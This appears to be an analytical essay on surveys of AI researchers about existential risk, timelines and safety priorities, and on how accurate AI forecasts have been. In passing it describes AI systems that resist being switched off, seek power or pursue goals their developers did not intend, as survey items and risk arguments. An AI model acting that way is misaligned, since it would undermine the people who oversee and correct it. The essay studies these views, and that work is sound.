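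AI Impacts compares a 4% response for this survey with its own 15%, but the 4% counts only the answers that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. They count everyone who started the survey, which gives 7.6%. AI Impacts also complains that the team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The team explains that it kept only people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. The more serious criticism is that the team reports no comparison between respondents and people who did not answer. It acknowledges that respondents probably selected themselves, and describes its method as convenience sampling. More respondents worked in Britain (11%) than in China (8%), which can't be true of AI researchers as a whole. A British university sent the survey, in English only, which probably contributed to this difference.

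The larger sample helps very little. Going from 2,778 answers to 4,260 reduces the random error on a figure of 40% from about 1.8 points to 1.5, but because the analysis includes only 4.3% of those invited, the extreme bounds would widen to between 2% and 97%. The London survey does have the advantage of covering a wider population, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and people in companies who post papers without publishing at the top conferences. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to ESPAI asking for probabilities at all, which they think treats researchers as if they had special access to the future. A better sample would not settle that objection, because it is about the questions asked.

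LEAP's organisers chose whom to invite. The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy, and more than half of the computer scientists are professors. Choosing the panel this way guarantees a mix of backgrounds and filters out people with no relevant knowledge. But the proportions reflect the organisers' judgement, so the panel's median isn't an estimate of what any larger group thinks. Someone willing to make forecasts every month for years may also be unusually interested in the subject. Sarma and colleagues see repeatedly questioning the same people as a way to separate real changes of mind from noise, but it doesn't make the original panel more representative.

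The audience at a public talk is an extreme case of self-selection. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the talk. Before it, their median answer for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, or about 50%, compared with 5% among ESPAI's researchers. Afterwards, the audience's median was about 70%.

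Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, so the result is almost no evidence of what experts think. The question was also different, because respondents had to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded and pick from a set of ranges. Still, another question, on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, had the same wording as in two earlier polls. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed in 2024, and 70% of American voters in 2023. In the audience, 93% agreed before Soares spoke. Some of that gap may come from the passage of time, but it shows how strongly an advertised topic can influence who takes part, and why ESPAI's vague invitation was worthwhile.

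### Who is an expert on arrival dates?

Even if the sample represents AI researchers, they may not be the right people to ask. People who publish at the main conferences know which methods have failed and why, and they can judge whether a task such as replicating a paper is close. But when HLMI arrives also depends on investment, chip supply and regulation, which they don't study. Only 7.6% of ESPAI's respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. Their dates didn't differ significantly by citations or years in the field. That weakens Mitchell's worry about junior respondents, at least for timelines, but it may also mean that people learn little about the question from doing research.

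Staff at the leading AI companies have information that nobody else has. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete reliably by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the relevant benchmark on 8 May, towards the end of the survey period. Before then, people at Anthropic could have known what the model could do, but most of the panel could not.

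They also have reasons to slant their answers. Many own shares in their employers, and confidentiality may stop them from explaining a forecast. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in a technology. Yet they cite older research which found that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. In their own survey, 7% of respondents in companies named hype as their main worry, against 4% of those in universities. So engineers may not share the confidence of their chief executives. The surveys provide little evidence on this, because people in industry were the least likely of the measured groups to answer ESPAI, and only 20 of LEAP's experts worked at one of five leading companies. A large confidential survey of those companies' technical staff would fill the biggest gap in the evidence.

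Academics are easier to reach, and most are freer to say that progress is slower or more dangerous than companies admit. They usually see a new model only when the public does, and few can afford to train one that large, so they may underestimate what will soon be possible. They too have a stake in the answer. For example, a professor whose own approach has lost out to ever larger models has a reason to doubt that larger models will go much further.

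Changing the mix of professions might not shift the forecast dates much. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on its first three rounds of questions, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Groups of about 70 are too small to reveal modest differences, and most of the questions were about 2030 and 2040 rather than AGI. But economists did not stand out as sceptical, or industry staff as enthusiastic, and experts disagreed far more within each profession than between professions. These comparisons don't show whether any group forecasts better than the others, which has to be judged from their record.

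## Do the surveys show that concern about AI risk is mainstream?

Whether concern about AI risk is mainstream depends on what counts as concern. The surveys provide strong evidence that most AI researchers want more safety research. They also suggest that most researchers think a catastrophe is possible enough to matter, if a 5% chance is enough to count, but that most do not think one is likely. Researchers disagreed in 2023 about whether AI development should slow down, and there is only thin evidence that opinion has moved since then.

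Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe may not predict whether they support more safety research or a slowdown. One researcher might put the chance at 1% and still want far more safety research, because she thinks the field does so little of it now. Another might put it at 20% and oppose a slowdown, because he expects a less careful company to take the lead.

### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

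In ESPAI's main question on risk, respondents estimate the chance that HLMI, if it ever exists, will turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" for humanity. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" will cause this, another the probability that AI will cause it "within the next 100 years", and the third the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause it.

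| Outcome | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | 2023 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, if HLMI exists | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |
| Extinction or similar, from future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Extinction or similar, from AI within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

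The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, according to AI Impacts. Its announcement of the December 2024 round doesn't give this figure, so the comparison ends at 2023.

Most researchers do not think a catastrophe is likely. On every version of the question, at least half the respondents put the chance at 10% or less. About one in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 25% or more, and 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Researchers were similarly optimistic in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in the summer of 2024, where 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% thought the risks were greater.

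Whether most researchers think catastrophe is likely enough to matter depends on the threshold. In 2023, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share who gave at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. The 51.4% must come from the question about control, because no other question had a median as high as 10%. The claim that "half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad" is therefore accurate for one of the four wordings.

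People who agree completely about what the researchers said can still disagree about how high the risk must be to justify action, and a survey of researchers can't establish which threshold is right. An airline would ground an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, and someone who considers extinction far worse than any other harm may want action at 0.1%. Someone who thinks the numbers are guesses may not want to act on 5% or even 10%.

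Many researchers who see a serious danger from AI are also optimists. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a similar result from a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

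The answers are also less consistent than the steady medians suggest. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents gave it a higher median and mean in both 2022 and 2023. The software assigned the questions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. Perhaps people find an outcome easier to believe when the question supplies a cause. AI Impacts argues that if the median is 5% for a narrow version of the question, the group must put the general risk at 5% or more. Applied to the control question, the same reasoning would put the general risk at 10% or more. It seems safer to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as a sign of how rough these estimates are.

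Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. On the direct question about extinction from AI advances, the mean rose slightly. Depending on which question they cited, someone could report that concern was falling or that it hadn't changed.

### What worries researchers most

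O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

The 3% figure measures researchers' priorities, but people have reported it as a measure of whether researchers are worried at all. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) makes this mistake in its title. The research team came close to it in a post for RAI UK titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which answers, "Our survey suggests not." A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction could still name misinformation instead, because it is already happening and she is sure it will get worse.

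The team's results on privacy show why the distinction matters. Only 4% of researchers named privacy as their main worry, but when the same survey let them choose several harms from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among the top three. The 4% figure therefore doesn't show that researchers don't care about privacy.

The result also depends on the categories. The team counted "alignment and control" separately from existential risk, and 4% of researchers gave answers of that kind. Some may have been thinking of a catastrophe, and others of a bank's software making bad decisions. Adding them all to the 3% gives about 7%, close to the figure for jobs. The total could be slightly lower, because the team allowed up to three categories per answer and some answers may have been counted in both.

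The two surveys agree about misinformation. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 1,345 people rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Next were the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (also 73%). So most researchers worry about several serious harms, and extinction is not their most common concern.

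In ESPAI, 54.7% of 671 respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. The question didn't specify which people or which concerns, so respondents may not have had extinction in mind. Still, if AI researchers broadly shared the public's fears, they would be unlikely to attribute them mostly to misunderstanding.

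*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because they thought it would make every other danger arrive faster and that laws and institutions would not keep up.

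We can't infer from this sample whether 80% of researchers agree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", in which AI designs better AI, and others at workshops on related subjects. Ten of the 25 who took part came through personal connections and recommendations. People who work on automating research, or write about its dangers, are more likely than most to think it important. The team did look for dissenters, and they say they are not claiming a consensus.

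The interviews are more useful for explaining why opinion varies. Staff at the leading companies said they regularly discussed AI improving itself and that their managers encouraged this. Academics more often described a culture of scepticism, and one participant said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Concern about AI improving itself may therefore be mainstream at AI companies but still embarrassing to voice in computer science departments. If so, signed statements and public interviews would understate concern among academics, and an anonymous questionnaire would measure it better.

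ESPAI suggests that the wider field takes the basic idea seriously. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents considered the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance of such a speedup within two years of HLMI.

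### More safety research

The best-supported of the four claims is that respondents want more safety research. In 2023, 70% of 1,329 respondents thought society should prioritize safety research more, a slightly larger share than in 2022.

The definition of safety research was broad, covering any research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", with examples that ranged from long-term existential risk to making a model's workings easier to understand. Someone worried about unfair lending software but not about extinction could answer "more". Grace and colleagues tested part of this by adding research on bias to the examples that some respondents saw, and the answers hardly changed. But even the original list was broad enough to appeal to people with very different worries, so the 70% doesn't show support for any one kind of safety research.

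ESPAI also asked narrower questions about the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want when it does exactly what they ask for. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about it, 41% of respondents called it a very important problem and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. That last result is a weaker endorsement than the 70% figure, and a funder choosing between alignment and other research should give it more weight.

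Respondents can easily say "more" when they don't have to give anything up, and none of these questions involved a choice between safety research and, for example, a larger computing budget for the respondent's own lab. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a result that does involve a trade-off. In the AAAI survey of 475 people, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. But each respondent could decide how much risk was acceptable.

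Smaller surveys have found similar concern. According to Intelligibberish, 78% of the experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain power and resist being switched off. Most of the experts evidently thought the danger deserved attention without knowing one of the main arguments for it. This is consistent with the broad support for safety research, but agreement that researchers should be concerned is weak evidence of what people think of the arguments.

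### Faster or slower?

In October 2023, ESPAI asked respondents what global pace of AI development over the following five years would make them most hopeful about humanity's future. They had to assume that a change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred change | Somewhat | Much |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 22.8% | 15.6% |
| Slower | 29.9% | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7% preferred slower progress, 38.4% preferred faster progress and 26.9% preferred the current speed. No majority wanted a slowdown, even with the usual objection removed that a careful company or country that slowed down would lose its lead to a careless one. More than three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower".

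The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues offers a partial update from the following summer. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. This is not clear evidence of a shift towards caution, because someone content with the existing pace would also disagree. The ESPAI answers look similar if we add up everyone who did not choose "much faster". Tech Brew also reported that researchers who believe AGI is inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to think the benefits outweigh the risks.

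"Current speed" meant something different in 2023, so a respondent who was comfortable with the pace that autumn might not be now that companies are close to automating much of their own research. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to impose restraint that no company can safely adopt alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. These are the views of a few prominent people, but they would have been surprising from company leaders in 2023.

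In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If that majority holds across the field, opinion has changed a great deal. Before relying on the result, readers would need to know who received the survey, how many answered and what the question said. A survey of people who attend safety workshops could produce the same majority without any change in the field. So could a question that asked about slowing down only if every country did the same, or only if AI had begun to improve itself. Until those details are clear, the 2023 result is more reliable, though it is three years old.

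The experts surveyed are also not always AI researchers. Brandt and Segal surveyed 350 foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and found wide agreement that governments and other institutions are not ready to govern the AI that could be coming. That finding is useful to diplomats, but it is not evidence of what AI researchers think, since they know different things and may want different policies.

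### Does ESPAI exaggerate the danger?

When the 2023 results came out, many headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American then collected objections from researchers who thought the survey made the field look more alarmed than it was. Some of the objections were about who answered, which is a separate problem from whether the questions distorted respondents' views.

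Thomas Dietterich objected that some questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. The question about extremely bad outcomes makes this assumption. Someone who gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever being built, and a 5% chance of disaster if it is, would answer 5% but see only a 4% chance of disaster by that route. But the three questions about extinction ask about AI advances or AI systems without telling respondents to assume HLMI, and their medians were just as high or higher, so the assumption can't explain most of the concern.

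Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this distracts from harms AI is already causing. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers believe in an existential risk, and that concerns about different harms together make a general case for care. AI Impacts notes that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned.

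Grace's reply justifies asking the question, but van Erven is right that the question omits the mechanism. One person who answers 5% may be thinking of an engineered virus, while another who gives the same answer may be thinking of an AI that seizes power. Their answers would support different policies, but the survey records them as the same.

AI Impacts accepts a related criticism, that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" combines different outcomes. It chose the phrase to include futures in which people survive but have no say over what happens to them. The survey can't show how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and AI Impacts thinks the share may be low, since some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. Headlines about wiping out humanity went further than the data. The combined wording is fine for finding out whether researchers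 see a chance of something terrible, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the 5% to estimate expected deaths.

A more damaging possibility is that people say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given in the ordinary format. If ESPAI's respondents reacted the same way, an answer of 5% would become roughly one in 20 million and would no longer suggest concern.

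AI Impacts offers several reasons to doubt that this would happen:

- Someone whose real estimate is one in a million, and who feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents gave 10% or more. If 5% is a clumsy way of writing a tiny number, it is hard to say what 10% or 50% would mean.
- People who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher figures. If comparing the risk with other unlikely events usually led people to lower it, those who had thought longest should have given the lowest figures.
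- AI Impacts knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are closer to what people believe.

The point about whole numbers is the most convincing, because it deals directly with the median answer. The point about people who had thought more is weaker, because worry may be the reason they thought about the subject, and people who decided early that the danger was negligible probably stopped thinking about it. The examples in the experiment may also have pushed people's estimates too low. One in a million looks like a sensible answer to someone who has just read about lightning, just as 5% does to someone filling in a box marked with a percent sign.

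AI Impacts could test this by giving the "1 in X" format to a random half of its next respondents. The objection applies less to questions where respondents chose from a list of words instead of giving a probability, such as those in which 70% wanted more safety research and 54% called alignment at least a very important problem.

### Who pays for the survey?

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and considers AI a major threat to humanity. Scientific American reports that some people suspect these ties influenced the survey questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI are uncomfortable with its focus on existential risk.

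Grace answers that this kind of work is easy to fund, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents to reduce bias in who replies, and it would be strange to spend money on reducing bias while secretly trying to create it. She adds that her colleagues disagree about the risk and that she has written one of the best accounts of the arguments against it.

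Her reply answers the charge of dishonesty well, but it doesn't address a milder worry. Funding may be easy to find because donors who fear AI want to know how many researchers share their fear. Even if nobody distorts the results, the donors' interests can determine which surveys are run and which questions are asked. ESPAI has better safeguards against this than any assurance about motives. Its questionnaire is published, so readers can judge the wording for themselves, and the results for 2016, 2022 and 2023 have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

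The same worry applies to O'Donovan and colleagues, who think that AI safety has given too much priority to speculative, long-term risks and present their 3% as a corrective. Their open question suits that view, just as ESPAI's direct question about extinction suits an organisation interested in existential risk. An open question measures what comes to mind first, so it will usually produce a low figure for any single danger. Asking people for the probability of a particular disaster makes them think about it and give a number, even if they had never considered it. Neither team had to cheat to get a result it liked, but readers who have seen only one of the surveys are likely to get a false picture.

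### What a signature adds

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Fortune (2026), their central worry is that AI may take over the design of its successors, and that those successors may have goals their developers did not intend.

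The signatories want to be able to slow AI development, but the statement doesn't call for a slowdown now. In their personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote only of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms". Both are among the 1,171 signatories, so it would be wrong to cite that total as the number of insiders who want AI development to slow.

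A list of signatures, however long, can't show what share of researchers agree, because it doesn't record how many people saw the statement or why others didn't sign. If 3,000 employees of the companies saw it, 1,171 signatures would be a large minority, but if 30,000 did, they would be about 4%. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, missed the email, disliked one sentence or worried about their manager's reaction. ESPAI has a known list of people invited, and its invitation hid the subject, whereas people sign a statement because of its subject.

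Signing the statement can show commitment, because signatories publicly put their names to a concern about their own industry, and colleagues, investors and journalists can hold them to it. ESPAI respondents answer in private and never have to defend their answers. Schulman said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows others share the concern and knows that the others know it too. A private survey can't make any individual's concern known in this way, although published results may help establish common knowledge. The statement also provides some evidence about the views of company staff, who were less likely than academics to answer ESPAI.

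Signing took more courage for some people than for others, however. An Anthropic employee needed little, because signing meant agreeing in public with the chief executive. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a more demanding test, a conditional pledge to make personal sacrifices to slow research on AI capabilities. The proposal includes a survey to find out under what circumstances researchers would act on their concern. A pledge to stop work would be stronger evidence of conviction than a signature on a request to the government, but it would still attract the most worried people first, so it would be no better as a measure of how common the worry is.

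### From concern to danger

Some people who work in AI worry about a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, about 1,000 researchers with recent papers at leading venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even a few dozen such responses would refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried, so the survey's low response rate does not affect this conclusion. The accuracy of the estimates does not affect it either, because the claim is only about what researchers believe.

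Whether AI is in fact dangerous is a question about the world, and there the quality of their judgement matters a great deal. One way to see how much their answers should count is to write

odds of serious danger after the survey = odds before × P(answers like these, if the danger is serious) / P(answers like these, if it is slight)

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 19. If researchers would be twice as likely to answer this way if the danger is serious as if it isn't, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 10%. If they would be only 1.1 times as likely, the reader's estimate should rise to about 5.5%.

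The ratio depends on how much researchers' opinions depend on the facts. An aircraft engineer who warns of a 10% chance of a crash can point to load tests and earlier crashes. AI researchers have no earlier case of AI causing extinction to learn from, and few of ESPAI's respondents had studied the subject closely. They had also seen many of the same articles and open letters, so the opinions of 1,000 worried researchers amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. But they know how AI systems are built and how they go wrong, so they would be well placed to notice if the fears rested on a simple technical mistake. A ratio somewhat above one seems reasonable, but the surveys don't provide enough information to calculate it.

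Researchers' concern is weak evidence of danger, and by the same reasoning, a lack of concern would have been weak evidence of safety if most of them had barely thought about the risk. It would have been reassuring if they had examined the danger carefully and found nothing.

Grace and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from the wide spread of answers. If there were strong evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it can't, and all experts understood it, the experts' estimates should be much closer together. The spread is therefore a reason to investigate, and to be suspicious of claims that experts have settled the matter either way.

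Some of ESPAI's less famous questions are closer to what researchers know. In 2023, 82.3% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 will find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. They were more doubtful that such systems will "take actions to attain power", an important step in many arguments that AI could cause human extinction. This was the only one of eleven traits with a median below an even chance. Only 20% of respondents gave better than even odds that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. It should be possible to check that forecast by the end of 2028.

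## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Since 2022, AI researchers and superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, especially in mathematics, though they have expected some physical skills too soon. Nobody can yet check their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because it does not exist yet, and most of them placed it decades away.

### How to score a probability

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

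score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 20% chance of rain scores 0.04 if the day stays dry and 0.64 if it rains. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, and the other one is zero only when she reports what she believes.

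One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because events that a good forecaster gives a 20% chance will sometimes happen. Scorers therefore check calibration across many questions, meaning whether events given a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. If forecasts of dates are well calibrated, roughly half of a long list of milestones should arrive before the dates by which forecasters gave them a 50% chance of arriving.

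There is almost no evidence for judging the accuracy of HLMI forecasts. ESPAI's 2016 curve gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect. A sceptic who gave 1% did about as well, since the two forecasts put the probability of the actual outcome at 90% and 99%. The result counts against anyone who was sure HLMI would arrive by 2025, but it is almost no help in choosing between 2040 and 2100. HLMI can also arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can build up a record on this question. The best available check is how well the same kinds of people did on questions that have been resolved.

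### Predictions from before the surveys

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

The 95 AI predictions that Google DeepMind's safety plan mentions come from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the experts' predictions closely resembled ones that had already failed. Most of the forecasters named a single year, gave no probability and had chosen to speak publicly, so their record is a poor guide to the accuracy of a pooled survey of thousands of people.

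Moving the forecasts of the past four years later would have made most of them less accurate, despite the rule of thumb that people in AI expect everything too soon.

### Milestones from ESPAI

Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a narrow task feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". Nobody can observe this kind of feasibility directly. A demonstration shows that the task was feasible by then, and perhaps a year earlier, but a task without one may be feasible too if no lab has tried it.

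The table compares some of the pooled dates with events. The 2016 dates count from the summer of that year.

| Task | Asked | 50% date | First plausible success | Grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | 2019, when the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player hold'em | It did not enter the tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | None by 2022 | Few: a leading research robot that year folded 30 to 40 garments an hour |
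| Beat the best StarCraft II players by watching the screen | 2016 | 2022 | 2019, when AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players | It read the game's data instead of video, and 99.8% is not everyone |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2024 | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex | Early versions often made mistakes |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors | 2016 | 2026 | 2022–23, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Whether software that spots AI writing counts as a plagiarism detector |
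| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2016 | 2050 | 2025, when DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper | It did not sit the paper under exam conditions |
| Write a song that passes for a new one by a given star | 2023 | By 2028 | Unsettled | A fake Drake song fooled many listeners in 2023, but a person had sung it before AI changed the voice |
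| Build a payment-processing site from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | 2025, with coding agents | Nobody has set an agreed test |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 | The AI also had to come up with the theorems |

If the results are judged generously, AI did every 2016 task in the table except the laundry earlier than researchers forecast. This doesn't tell us how often the forecasts were too late overall, because the tasks are not a random sample and AI successes get more attention than tasks AI hasn't yet done. The sizes of the errors are more informative. Researchers were off by a few years on poker and Python and by 25 years on the Putnam. By 2023 they had corrected part of the Putnam error, forecasting that AI would do it in less than ten years. The 2022 dates were on average a year later than the 2023 dates, so where the 2023 dates proved too late, the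 2022 dates were mostly further off.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate. In 2025 it scored the forecasts on questions whose answers were known by then. Four of those questions were about AI: scores on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

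| Question | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability for what happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, the superforecasters scored 0.95 on this question and the experts 0.84, so knowing the field helped only a little.

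Across the settled questions on all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters start from how fast things usually change, which is sound for most questions but not for AI in these years. The Institute also found no clear link between a person's accuracy and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. However, four questions are a small sample, and they are not independent, because the same burst of progress in language models determined the outcome of all four.

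### The forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The website AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. They were fairly junior, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
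| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. However, an announcement part-way through the survey helped people who answered later. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced a model called o3 with much stronger results, including 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median twelve-month forecast for FrontierMath from people who answered before the announcement was already out of date by the end of 2024, a few weeks after they made it.

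The same respondents were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that this doesn't explain the whole error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

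The forecasters also overestimated public worry about technology. The median forecaster thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

OpenAI rates how dangerous its own models are. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's accuracy.

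### The mathematics case

Several surveys have asked when AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven unsolved mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each. Forecasters like these problems because they are famous, hard and clearly defined. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, without AI.

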